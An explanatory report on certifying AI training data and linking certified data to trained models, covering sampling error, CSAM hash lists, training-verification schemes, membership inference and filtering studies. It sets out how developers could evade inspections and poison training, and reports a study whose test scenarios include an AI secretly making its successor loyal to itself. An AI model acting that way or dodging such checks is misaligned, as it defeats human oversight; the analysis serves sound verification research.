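Suppose a dataset has a million items, of which 50,000 (5%) are bad, and the classifier catches 30% of the bad items and wrongly flags 0.4% of the good ones. It flags 15,000 bad items and 3,800 good ones, or 18,800 in all. The measured pass rate is 98.1%, so the dataset passes, although its true pass rate is 95%.

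A more sensitive classifier can cause a much better dataset to fail. Suppose only 10,000 of the million items are bad, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It flags 9,000 bad items and 19,800 good ones, so the measured pass rate is 97.1% and the dataset fails, even though its true pass rate is 99%. A company that chooses its own classifier therefore has a reason to choose a lenient one. The standard calls for classifiers that cover every listed risk but sets no minimum accuracy for them.

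Inspectors could correct for these errors if they knew how large they were:

True share of bad items = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first dataset, this is (1.88% − 0.4%) / (30% − 0.4%), which gives the correct answer of 5%. Inspectors could estimate both rates by running the classifier on the 4,000 items that people have already checked. About 200 of those items would be bad, and the classifier would flag about 60 of them. This would take little extra work, but the standard does not call for it.

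The hand check offers some protection in the meantime, because a dataset with 5% bad items has only a 0.2% chance of passing if readers catch every bad item. But if tired readers overlook a quarter of them, they will find about 150 in a sample of 4,000, and the dataset will usually pass.

The standard also does not stop a company from using the same classifier to filter its data and then to check it. Once the company has removed everything the classifier flags, the classifier will flag nothing in the check, and the measured pass rate will be 100%. In the first example, filtering would remove 18,800 items and leave 35,000 bad ones among 981,200, or 3.6%. That dataset would also pass the hand check about nine times in ten. A filter that misses 70% of the bad material can therefore bring a dataset at the 5% limit within both pass marks. A certifier should at least use a different classifier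 from the company's, preferably one it has not seen.

### Checking every file against a list

Even a handful of images of child sexual abuse in a dataset is too many, so developers and child-protection groups search whole datasets for known images.

Software calculates a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, for every file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known illegal files. With a cryptographic hash such as MD5, only exact copies match, so the search misses pictures that have been cropped or resaved. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA gives similar pictures similar codes, so it can catch altered copies, but someone has to decide how similar two codes must be to count as a match.

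The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion captioned links to web images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. Thiel used both kinds of hash, classifiers, and a search for similar pictures. The search turned up new candidates, which outside parties then verified. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it could.

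The investigation of LAION-5B found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, according to LAION (2024), the non-profit that compiled the dataset. A random sample of 4,000 links would have had about a 0.07% chance of including at least one of them. The dataset could easily have passed a 96% test for such material while containing images that are illegal to possess.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It already had hashes of the original images, which researchers had calculated in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping in false images. LAION compared these with about 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with a shorter list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them, and more than half were probably dead by then. LAION also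 removed tens of millions of other links to images that its software rated as very probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. The new version has about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions.

The Internet Watch Foundation's list matched 18 links, the Canadian list 1,129 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links therefore matched only Thiel's list, which exists because he had investigated this dataset. An inspector with only the first two lists would have missed nearly half of the links and could still have truthfully stated that the dataset contained no remaining matches. A certificate of this kind needs to name the lists, their dates and the type of hash, and it should expire because the lists grow.

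LAION's original filters had let these links through, and LAION concluded that filters alone could not reliably keep such material out of datasets this large. It recommended that anyone compiling data from the web obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all told Bloomberg that they now routinely search their training data for child sex abuse material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). A bill in the U.S. Congress would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting such material in training datasets.

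Even when a company checks every item, most of the matches it finds can be false, as happened at Amazon. In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from public sources and found 1,098,047 possible matches, all of which it removed before training and reported to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, and Amazon put the share of false positives at 99.60%. The company had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that false matches can occur when the threshold is low enough, and that Amazon had probably reported so many matches without human review.

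Even if "billions" means only two billion, the detector wrongly flagged only about one item in 1,800, but genuine abuse images were so much rarer that nearly all the alarms were false. This hardly matters to a developer that only wants clean data, since it loses a million harmless files out of billions. It matters much more to an inspector who reports the number of matches as the number of illegal files, or to the police who have to follow up the matches.

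Amazon also could not provide details of where the images had come from. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that her organisation could do nothing with the reports. Other companies had sent far fewer reports, but with enough detail for NCMEC to pass useful information to the police. A cleaned dataset can therefore pass a search for illegal files while the people who published those files remain untraced because provenance records are missing.

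List matching would cover only a small part of what the Chinese standard forbids, because nobody has a list of every web page containing a harmful falsehood or an insult to people from a particular region. Inspectors still need sampling and classifiers for most of the 29 risks.

### Testing the answers as well

The Chinese procedure tests the model as well as the data. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks: the 29 that apply to data, plus seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Inspectors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model. People and software check the answers separately, and each check must find at least 90% of them free of the listed risks. The rule applies to the model's own output, before any other program cleans it up.

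This test has sampling error too. With 1,000 questions and a result of 90%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. The result also depends on how hard the questions are, and the company writes them. A model that refused every question would score very well, so inspectors also ask the model being tested at least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

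The standard also requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and to deal with any they find. This partly makes up for the check for poisoned data being optional, though a backdoor with an unknown trigger is also hard to find in a model.

Inspectors can test a model's answers no matter what data the company used to train it. But the pass rates for the data are useful only if the company trained the model on the same data it showed the inspectors.

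## How to prove that a model was trained on the certified data

Inspectors certify a dataset before the developer trains the model that the public will use. After the inspection, the developer can add unchecked data, leave out some of the certified data, or repeat some parts more often than others. If 1% of a dataset comes from one forum, and the developer uses that part 20 times and the rest once, the forum makes up about 17% of the training data, even though every file is certified.

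Developers can have good reasons to give some training data more weight than the rest. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weighting minority views more heavily, which can make a model less biased than its data. The paper concludes that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. To connect a certificate to a model, an inspector therefore needs evidence about the training run as well as the data.

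### What the inspector gets to see

Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure, from written descriptions (1a and 1b) to access to the data itself (2a to 2c).

| Level | What the developer provides | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data: sources, size, cleaning, personal or copyrighted content | That a record of origin exists, but not that it is true |
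| 1b | A description of the supply chain: licences, contracts, consent, labellers | Origin, by comparing the record with contracts and asking suppliers |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about whether a given document is in the data | Absence of particular documents, if the answers are honest |
| 2b | A sample or part of the data | Accuracy, representativeness and the rate of common faults, if the sample is fair |
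| 2c | All the data | All of these, plus an exact search for known files |

Full access is enough for a certifier to test whether the dataset's origin is on record, whether listed material is absent, and whether the data is accurate and representative for a stated use. Full access does not establish that the model was trained on this data or that the model will behave safely.

To confirm that the developer used the disclosed data, an inspector can compare how well the model predicts that data with how well it predicts similar data it was not trained on. Confirming that the developer used nothing else is much harder because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the inspector does not know what other data to test for.

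### Signed fingerprints

A certifier must first record exactly which data it inspected. It can do this with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which gives each file a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

For a large dataset, engineers combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. Take four files that contain only the letters a, b, c and d:

1. Software hashes each file. The codes begin ca978112, 3e23e816, 2e7d2c03 and 18ac3e73.
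2. It joins the full codes for a and b and hashes the result, which gives a code beginning e5a01fee. The same step for c and d gives bffe0b34.
3. It joins those two codes and hashes them again. The result, 14ede5e8, is the root.
4. The certifier signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If someone changes c to a capital C, the file's code becomes 6b23c0d5, and every code above it changes, including the root. The developer can also prove that c belongs to the dataset without revealing the other files. It gives the inspector c, the code for d, and the code for the pair a and b, and the inspector uses them to recompute the root and check that it matches the signed one. For a billion files, this list of supplied codes, called a Merkle path, has only about 30 codes and takes up less than a kilobyte.

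A matching root proves that the data has not changed since the certifier signed it. It does not prove that anyone trained a model on the data, or that the data is good, since a poisoned dataset also has a root. In *The Article 10 verification gap*, Henry, who founded a company called Veraxis, proposes that European authorities use signed roots to check what companies tell them about their datasets under the AI Act. Henry writes that an authority could check a signature in under a second without seeing the data. The authority would then know which dataset a company's documents describe, but someone would still have to examine the data to find out whether it is representative.

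Fingerprints can make sampling fairer. In Mbodji and colleagues' scheme, the sponsor registers the dataset's root fingerprint, and a public random number then determines which items the checkers examine. This prevents the sponsor from picking a flattering sample, which a company assessing itself under the Chinese standard could do. The scheme is still a research plan.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends signatures to the datasets, training code, settings, finished parameters and software that runs the model. Each of these has a record with a signed hash and links to the records it depends on. If someone swaps the parameters after release, their hash no longer matches the signed one. However, the link from the data to the parameters is only a signed statement, because nobody can tell from two hashes whether one file produced the other.

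Safronov and colleagues caution that the scheme depends on honest data providers and signing authorities, so "trusted" does not mean "secure". They have not yet developed a way to withdraw signatures when a dataset turns out to be poisoned. For petabyte-scale datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the blocks, but a change in any other block would then go unnoticed.

### Re-running parts of the training

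An inspector could settle the matter by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper procedure:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would give a different start and a different order, so the developer cannot train first and invent a matching dataset later.
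2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters.
3. Afterwards, it gives the inspector the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data that the model should just have seen. Models do unusually well on recent data, and the effect fades, so an invented checkpoint stands out.
5. The inspector re-runs suspicious segments and compares the resulting parameters with the developer's. They have to be close but not identical, because the chips introduce small random differences.

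The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and divided its training into 18 segments. Using 1% of the data, the tests in step 4 would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. The tests exposed records that combined two different training runs, artificial checkpoints, and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the data.

Undeclared data is harder to catch because the inspector cannot test the model on text the developer has withheld. Re-running a segment revealed extra computer code that made up 5% of the data, but the inspector has to choose the right segment. If the developer has added data to one of the 18 segments and the inspector re-runs two at random, the chance of catching it is 11%. A large addition also causes a suspicious jump in the parameters, but a small one may not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method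 cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer needs all the data in advance to calculate the seed.

Newer methods check many small steps instead of a few long segments. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds software that records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every training update, along with a hash of the data. Each signed record depends on the one before, so nobody can remove or replace a record without breaking the chain. The software repeats a random 1% of the updates during training and checks that the declared data produces the recorded result. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19% on the main setup.

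If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k altered updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. If a developer plants 250 poisoned documents, each in a different update, the chance of catching at least one is about 92%. If the developer could pack them all into five updates, the chance would be about 5%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any addition large enough to poison a model, but they spread the added data evenly over the run.

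Their fast version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academic researchers, for whom they designed a public leaderboard, but a government would be relying on it against a company that owns the machines and may have billions of dollars at stake.

In the scheme in *SciCheck* (2026), another scientist repeats parts of the training. The developer first publishes a Merkle root of its checkpoints. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments the scientist repeats, so the developer cannot prepare only those segments. But whoever repeats them needs suitable hardware and access to valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this work in a data centre that both sides trust.

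### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a developer can do this for AI training by publishing fingerprints of the data and parameters, expressing the training as a large set of equations, and answering random mathematical challenges about them.

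The challenges work because two different polynomials of degree three, such as x³ + 2x and x³ + 5, can be equal for at most three values of x. If the developer's polynomial is wrong, the inspector will almost certainly detect the error by picking x at random from billions of possibilities.

Such a proof could establish that the fingerprinted data, put through the declared training program, produced the fingerprinted model. It would also rule out undeclared data during that run, because an extra batch would break the equations. This is much stronger evidence than a spot check, but producing it takes a great deal of computing:

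| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens, without training | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |

The figures for VeriLoRA and zkLLM come from Xia and colleagues, and those for Kaizen come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware with different settings.

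VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a training step as to carry it out. At 249 seconds per proof, a company that fine-tuned a model for 1,000 steps would need almost three days on one chip to prove about four minutes of training. That could be worth paying for if the model were valuable, such as a medical one. At the same ratio, three months of pre-training would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current techniques. But the title of a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, which Liu and Sharma cite, states that zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training is possible.

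VeriLoRA also covers only fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on and keeps the original parameters fixed. If the original model was trained on stolen books, a perfect proof of the fine-tuning would not reveal it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could also prove that the developer kept to limits on how much data it took from each source. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds a step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the model it used as not reported.

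Other systems prove narrower claims. In one by Liang and colleagues, the developer fixes the model's parameters before an auditor chooses test questions, then proves the model's score. The developer therefore cannot tune the model to the questions or swap in a better model. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters on a text of 512 tokens. But the proof doesn't show what data the model was trained on, because a model trained on entirely different data can earn the same score.

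An auditor may also want to ask questions about secret data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes an earlier system, ZKAudit, which can prove how a developer trained a model and then answer questions about the data, such as whether it contains copyrighted works. ZKAudit's published examples include a compact image model and a recommendation system. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure does not stay secret, because it is part of what the auditor verifies.

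A faster alternative is to use special chips that run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran. An inspector then has to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of the mathematics.

### Working backwards from the finished model

People outside the company usually have no record of the training, but they can still try membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined this as determining from a model's responses whether a given data record was in its training data. The method relies on models' tendency to predict text better if they have trained on it.

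Some documents are easy to predict, so the best methods compare the model under investigation with reference models. Suppose researchers train 128 similar models, about half of them on a certain article. The average penalty for wrong predictions on the article is 2.1 for the models that trained on it and 2.4 for the others. If the model under investigation has a penalty of 2.15, it probably trained on the article. However, the penalties of the two groups usually overlap a great deal, so the result is often wrong.

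Researchers commonly measure a test's accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well a strong method could do. When they trained models on each document once, as is common in pre-training, the AUC never reached 0.7. For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half as much data.

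Methods that need less computation do worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared training documents with documents written after training. Hayes and colleagues explain that newer documents differ in other ways, so a test can appear to detect training data when it is detecting dates or topics.

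Even a more accurate test would not necessarily prove that a model was trained on particular data. Suppose a newspaper tests a million of its articles and 10,000 come back positive. If the test wrongly flags 1% of articles that the model never saw, the newspaper should expect about 10,000 positives even if the model trained on none of them. If the error rate is 0.1%, it should expect only about 1,000, and 10,000 would be strong evidence of training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the newspaper cannot determine the error rate. To do so, it would need a version of the model trained without its articles, but it can neither see the full training data nor afford to train such a model.

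Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag records that resemble training data but were not part of it. They imagine a court case in which the accused company demonstrates this to the jury.

A data owner can get better evidence by preparing before the data is published. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting unusual strings called canaries. For example, the owner could make 1,000 random strings, choose one at random and publish only that one. A model that wasn't trained on the published string would have a one in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all the others. A certifier could plant canaries in a dataset to check that the developer used it. But a developer who identified the canaries could train on them and leave out the rest of the dataset.

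Zhang and colleagues also accept as sound evidence watermarked data and long passages that a model reproduces from memory. All of these methods can show that a model learned from particular data. If they find nothing, the model may still have trained on the data without retaining a detectable trace.

### Ruling out undeclared data

To certify that a model learned *only* from approved data, a government would have to rule out training on any other data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists even a narrower task, verifying that a model did not train on one particular dataset, as a subject for future research. A developer can keep an accurate record of the certified run and still have several places to hide extra data.

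A developer can start with a model that has already been trained on other data. An inspector can prevent this by requiring random starting parameters that anyone can recalculate, as Choi and colleagues do. But most companies that build specialised products start with somebody else's pre-trained model, and they may have no record of the data it was trained on.

The developer can also continue training after the certified run. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can hash them and see that they have changed. Customers who use the model over the internet cannot do this, so they would need each answer to come with a proof that the certified model produced it. These proofs may soon be affordable. Xia and colleagues write that one company, Attestable, reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip.

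The certified dataset can itself contain forbidden material. A developer could train one model on pirated textbooks, have it write a million lessons, submit the lessons for certification as synthetic data, and train a second model on them. The hashes would match, and a zero-knowledge proof of the second model's training would be valid. A search for copied sentences might find nothing. An inspector would have to ask how the developer made the lessons, then request the training record of the model that wrote them.

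To find secret training runs, inspectors would need to monitor the computers as well as the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that occasionally save a signed snapshot of part of the model in their memory. The developer would then have to show that its declared training record accounts for every snapshot. The 2025 report rated the feasibility of this method as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. The method would work only for chips the inspectors knew about.

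## What the contents of a dataset predict about a model

A government that could prove exactly which data a model learned from would still have to judge how that data affects the model's behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same model several times, changing only the data each time, and compare the results. In these experiments, the contents of the data predict fairly well what a model does not know, but are less reliable for predicting whom its mistakes will affect and whether it will do what its developers want.

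### Missing knowledge

If a specialised subject is absent from the training data, the model will probably know little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether filtering the data could keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on such subjects and dropped every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in the final part, which uses better data. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

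The test questions covered harmless knowledge related to dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer in the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

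Developers more often deal with dangerous knowledge after pre-training, by teaching the model to refuse or by suppressing what it has learned. Anyone who can download the model can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times as much as models with the best protection added after pre-training. Those 300 million tokens are still only about 0.05% of the amount in the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be harder to obtain, because the harmless documents and questions they used cost over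 $200,000 to produce.

The filter also fails when the information is in the prompt. When the researchers asked the filtered models 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing each answer, the models did well. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer. A certificate that the data contains no hazardous biology therefore predicts what a model can recall, but not what it can do with a search engine. The extra danger may be small, since a person with a search engine could find the same page without the model.

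Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless capabilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which means the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect.

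In the same experiment, an inspector who looked only at the classifiers' test scores would have recommended the wrong filter. The researchers compared their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions scored highest. But when they combined it with a smaller classifier in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

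A filter's effect also depends on whether it removes whole documents or only parts of them. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to stop them learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases wherever these occurred, it was as bad as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, and it scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams. Models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, an earlier model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. An inspector who counted medical documents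 in the filtered data might therefore find almost none and still miss most of the medical content that remained.

A model can also lack knowledge that is in its training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a language model and directed most of what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language into a separate module for each subject. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without that data. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, although the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens. A developer could keep the virology module on for approved laboratories and switch it off for everyone else. An inspector who found virology in the data could not tell from the data that the public version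 lacked that knowledge.

Several companies now say they filter their pre-training data. OpenAI states that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the data for a model it released for download, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, a researcher behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Her team found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A certifier with access to the data could at least provide those details.

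### Errors for particular groups

Models are often less accurate about groups of people who are rare in the training data. One reason is that training reduces the total number of errors, and a small group contributes few of them.

Suppose a hypothetical blood test gives results spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both sexes. Men are ill if their result is 50 or more, and women if theirs is 40 or more. A simple model learns a single cut-off from 1,000 patients, 900 of them men. It learns to use 50, which misses 10 sick women, because a cut-off of 40 would wrongly flag 90 healthy men.

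| Training data | Cut-off with the fewest errors | Errors among men | Errors among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 men, 100 women | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| 500 men, 500 women | Anything from 40 to 50 | 0% to 10% | 10% to 0% |
| 900 men, 100 women, each woman counted ten times | 40 | 10% | 0% |
| 900 men, 100 women, with sex recorded | 50 for men, 40 for women | 0% | 0% |

If half the hospital's patients are women, the second dataset is representative, but every cut-off from 40 to 50 gives 50 errors in total, so the model could still make all of them on women. The last dataset is badly unbalanced, but the model makes no errors because it can treat the sexes differently. These two datasets show why Shen and colleagues call representative data neither necessary nor sufficient. Developers can do the extra counting in the third row inside the training program, and Shen and colleagues note that no current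 transparency requirement covers it.

The number of people in a group can matter more than the group's share of the dataset. With 100 women in the data, the nearest results on either side of the true cut-off are typically about 2 points apart, which is close enough to locate it. With 10 women, they are about 18 points apart, which is too far apart to locate it. A dataset of a million patients would include 10,000 women even if they made up only 1% of it, and that would be plenty for this test.

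Groups also differ in how much a model can learn about them from data on other groups. Maiwald and colleagues showed this by training protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. They had the models rank mutations by their effect and measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. In the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viruses lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. Results for other proteins barely changed.

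The training data contained no proteins from either family, so an inspector who counted them would have predicted the same loss for both. The losses may have differed partly because the ordinary models were best at retroviruses to begin with, so their performance there could fall further. Human groups are far more alike than families of viruses, and the sizes of these effects will not carry over. But to know whether a model makes more errors for women, or for any other group, a certifier has to test the model on them. The composition of the data mostly helps the certifier decide what to test.

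### General ability

Developers often have to choose among several datasets for a large model. Training the large model on each would be too expensive, so they train small proxy models and assume that the dataset that works best for those will also work best for the large one.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often small models can show which of two datasets will produce the better large model. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. Some datasets came from different sources, and others were filtered versions of the same source. For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the one that produced the better small models also produced the better 1-billion-parameter models, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

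Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. The 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so that is about 240 correct predictions, compared with about 150 by chance. Training data increased in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation required increased with the square of the model's size. A model with 150 million parameters therefore needed only about 2% as much computation as one with a billion.

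The accuracy varied widely between tests. Very small models could predict the results of an easy science exam, but only models close to full size could predict the results of a yes-or-no test. Chance was part of the problem, because for some datasets the scores of large models trained on the same data varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Nobody could reliably separate two datasets whose scores were closer than that. The predictions often improved when the researchers measured how much probability a small model gave to the right answer instead of counting its correct answers. On several tests, this gave over 80% accuracy with 0.01% of the computing.

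Small models will rank two datasets wrongly for large models when one dataset is better for small models and the other for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers made five filtered versions of a raw web text dataset of 670 million tokens, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. For models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions were better than the raw text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text beat all five once the models had trained on it enough times. As the researchers increased the computing, the raw text went from the worst dataset to the best.

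Large models even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appeared on the same page. The researchers estimate that a raw archive of 240 trillion tokens could become better than a standard filtered version when training uses about 10³⁰ calculations. The largest *DataDecide* models used less than a billionth of that, so developers have good reason to keep filtering for now. But a regulator who treated "low-quality" text as a defect would be making a judgement that depends on the size of the model.

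A regulator could afford to train proxy models, but they would make a poor pass-or-fail test. They rank datasets against each other, while a certificate needs a fixed standard. The regulator could require a dataset to do at least as well as a public reference dataset, but if a fifth of its verdicts were wrong, it would probably face many appeals. The best commercial models are also much larger than the billion-parameter models that *DataDecide* set out to predict. Finally, the tests measure ability, not safety, and a dataset that makes a model better at biology may also make it more dangerous.

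A regulator could train a small proxy model on the certified data and give it an exam on the forbidden subject, but a low score would not by itself show that a filter had removed dangerous knowledge, because small models fail such exams even without filtering. Rathi and Radford could not use medical exams to test their filters on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered models did too badly. In the protein study, filtering had no significant effect on predictions about mutations until the models reached 650 million parameters. The regulator would at least have to train a second small model on unfiltered data and check that it scored higher on the exam.

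Proxy models are more useful to the developer than to a certifier, because the developer can compare dozens of options and correct a bad choice later. A certifier could reasonably ask to see those comparisons as evidence of how the developer chose its data.

### Attitudes

Training data contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model that learns to predict such text might also learn that AI assistants behave this way. Chen and colleagues suggested removing documents that describe or encourage such behaviour, and a later experiment tested a broad version of the idea.

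In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI (9.3% of the main pre-training data). The third and fourth had ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

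The researchers then gave the models questions that each described a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the developers or users would want). For instance, an AI designing its successor might have to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

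| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The best model was trained on all the stories about treacherous computers that the ordinary model was trained on. An inspector who ranked the datasets by how little bad material they contained would have put the wrong one first. The good examples made up only about 1% of the tokens, and few sampling plans would give much weight to such a small share.

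All four models then had the same post-training, which included about 176,000 examples meant to make them safer. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with extra stories about bad AI had started out worse than the ordinary one but now behaved better. The pre-training data had a lasting effect, but an inspector would have expected the stories about bad AI to make the model worse.

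Choosing between two written answers is also very different from running a company's computers for a day. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier work, including that of Tice and colleagues, had not covered the largest models, the post-training that teaches models to reason, or realistic tasks in which a model acts on its own.

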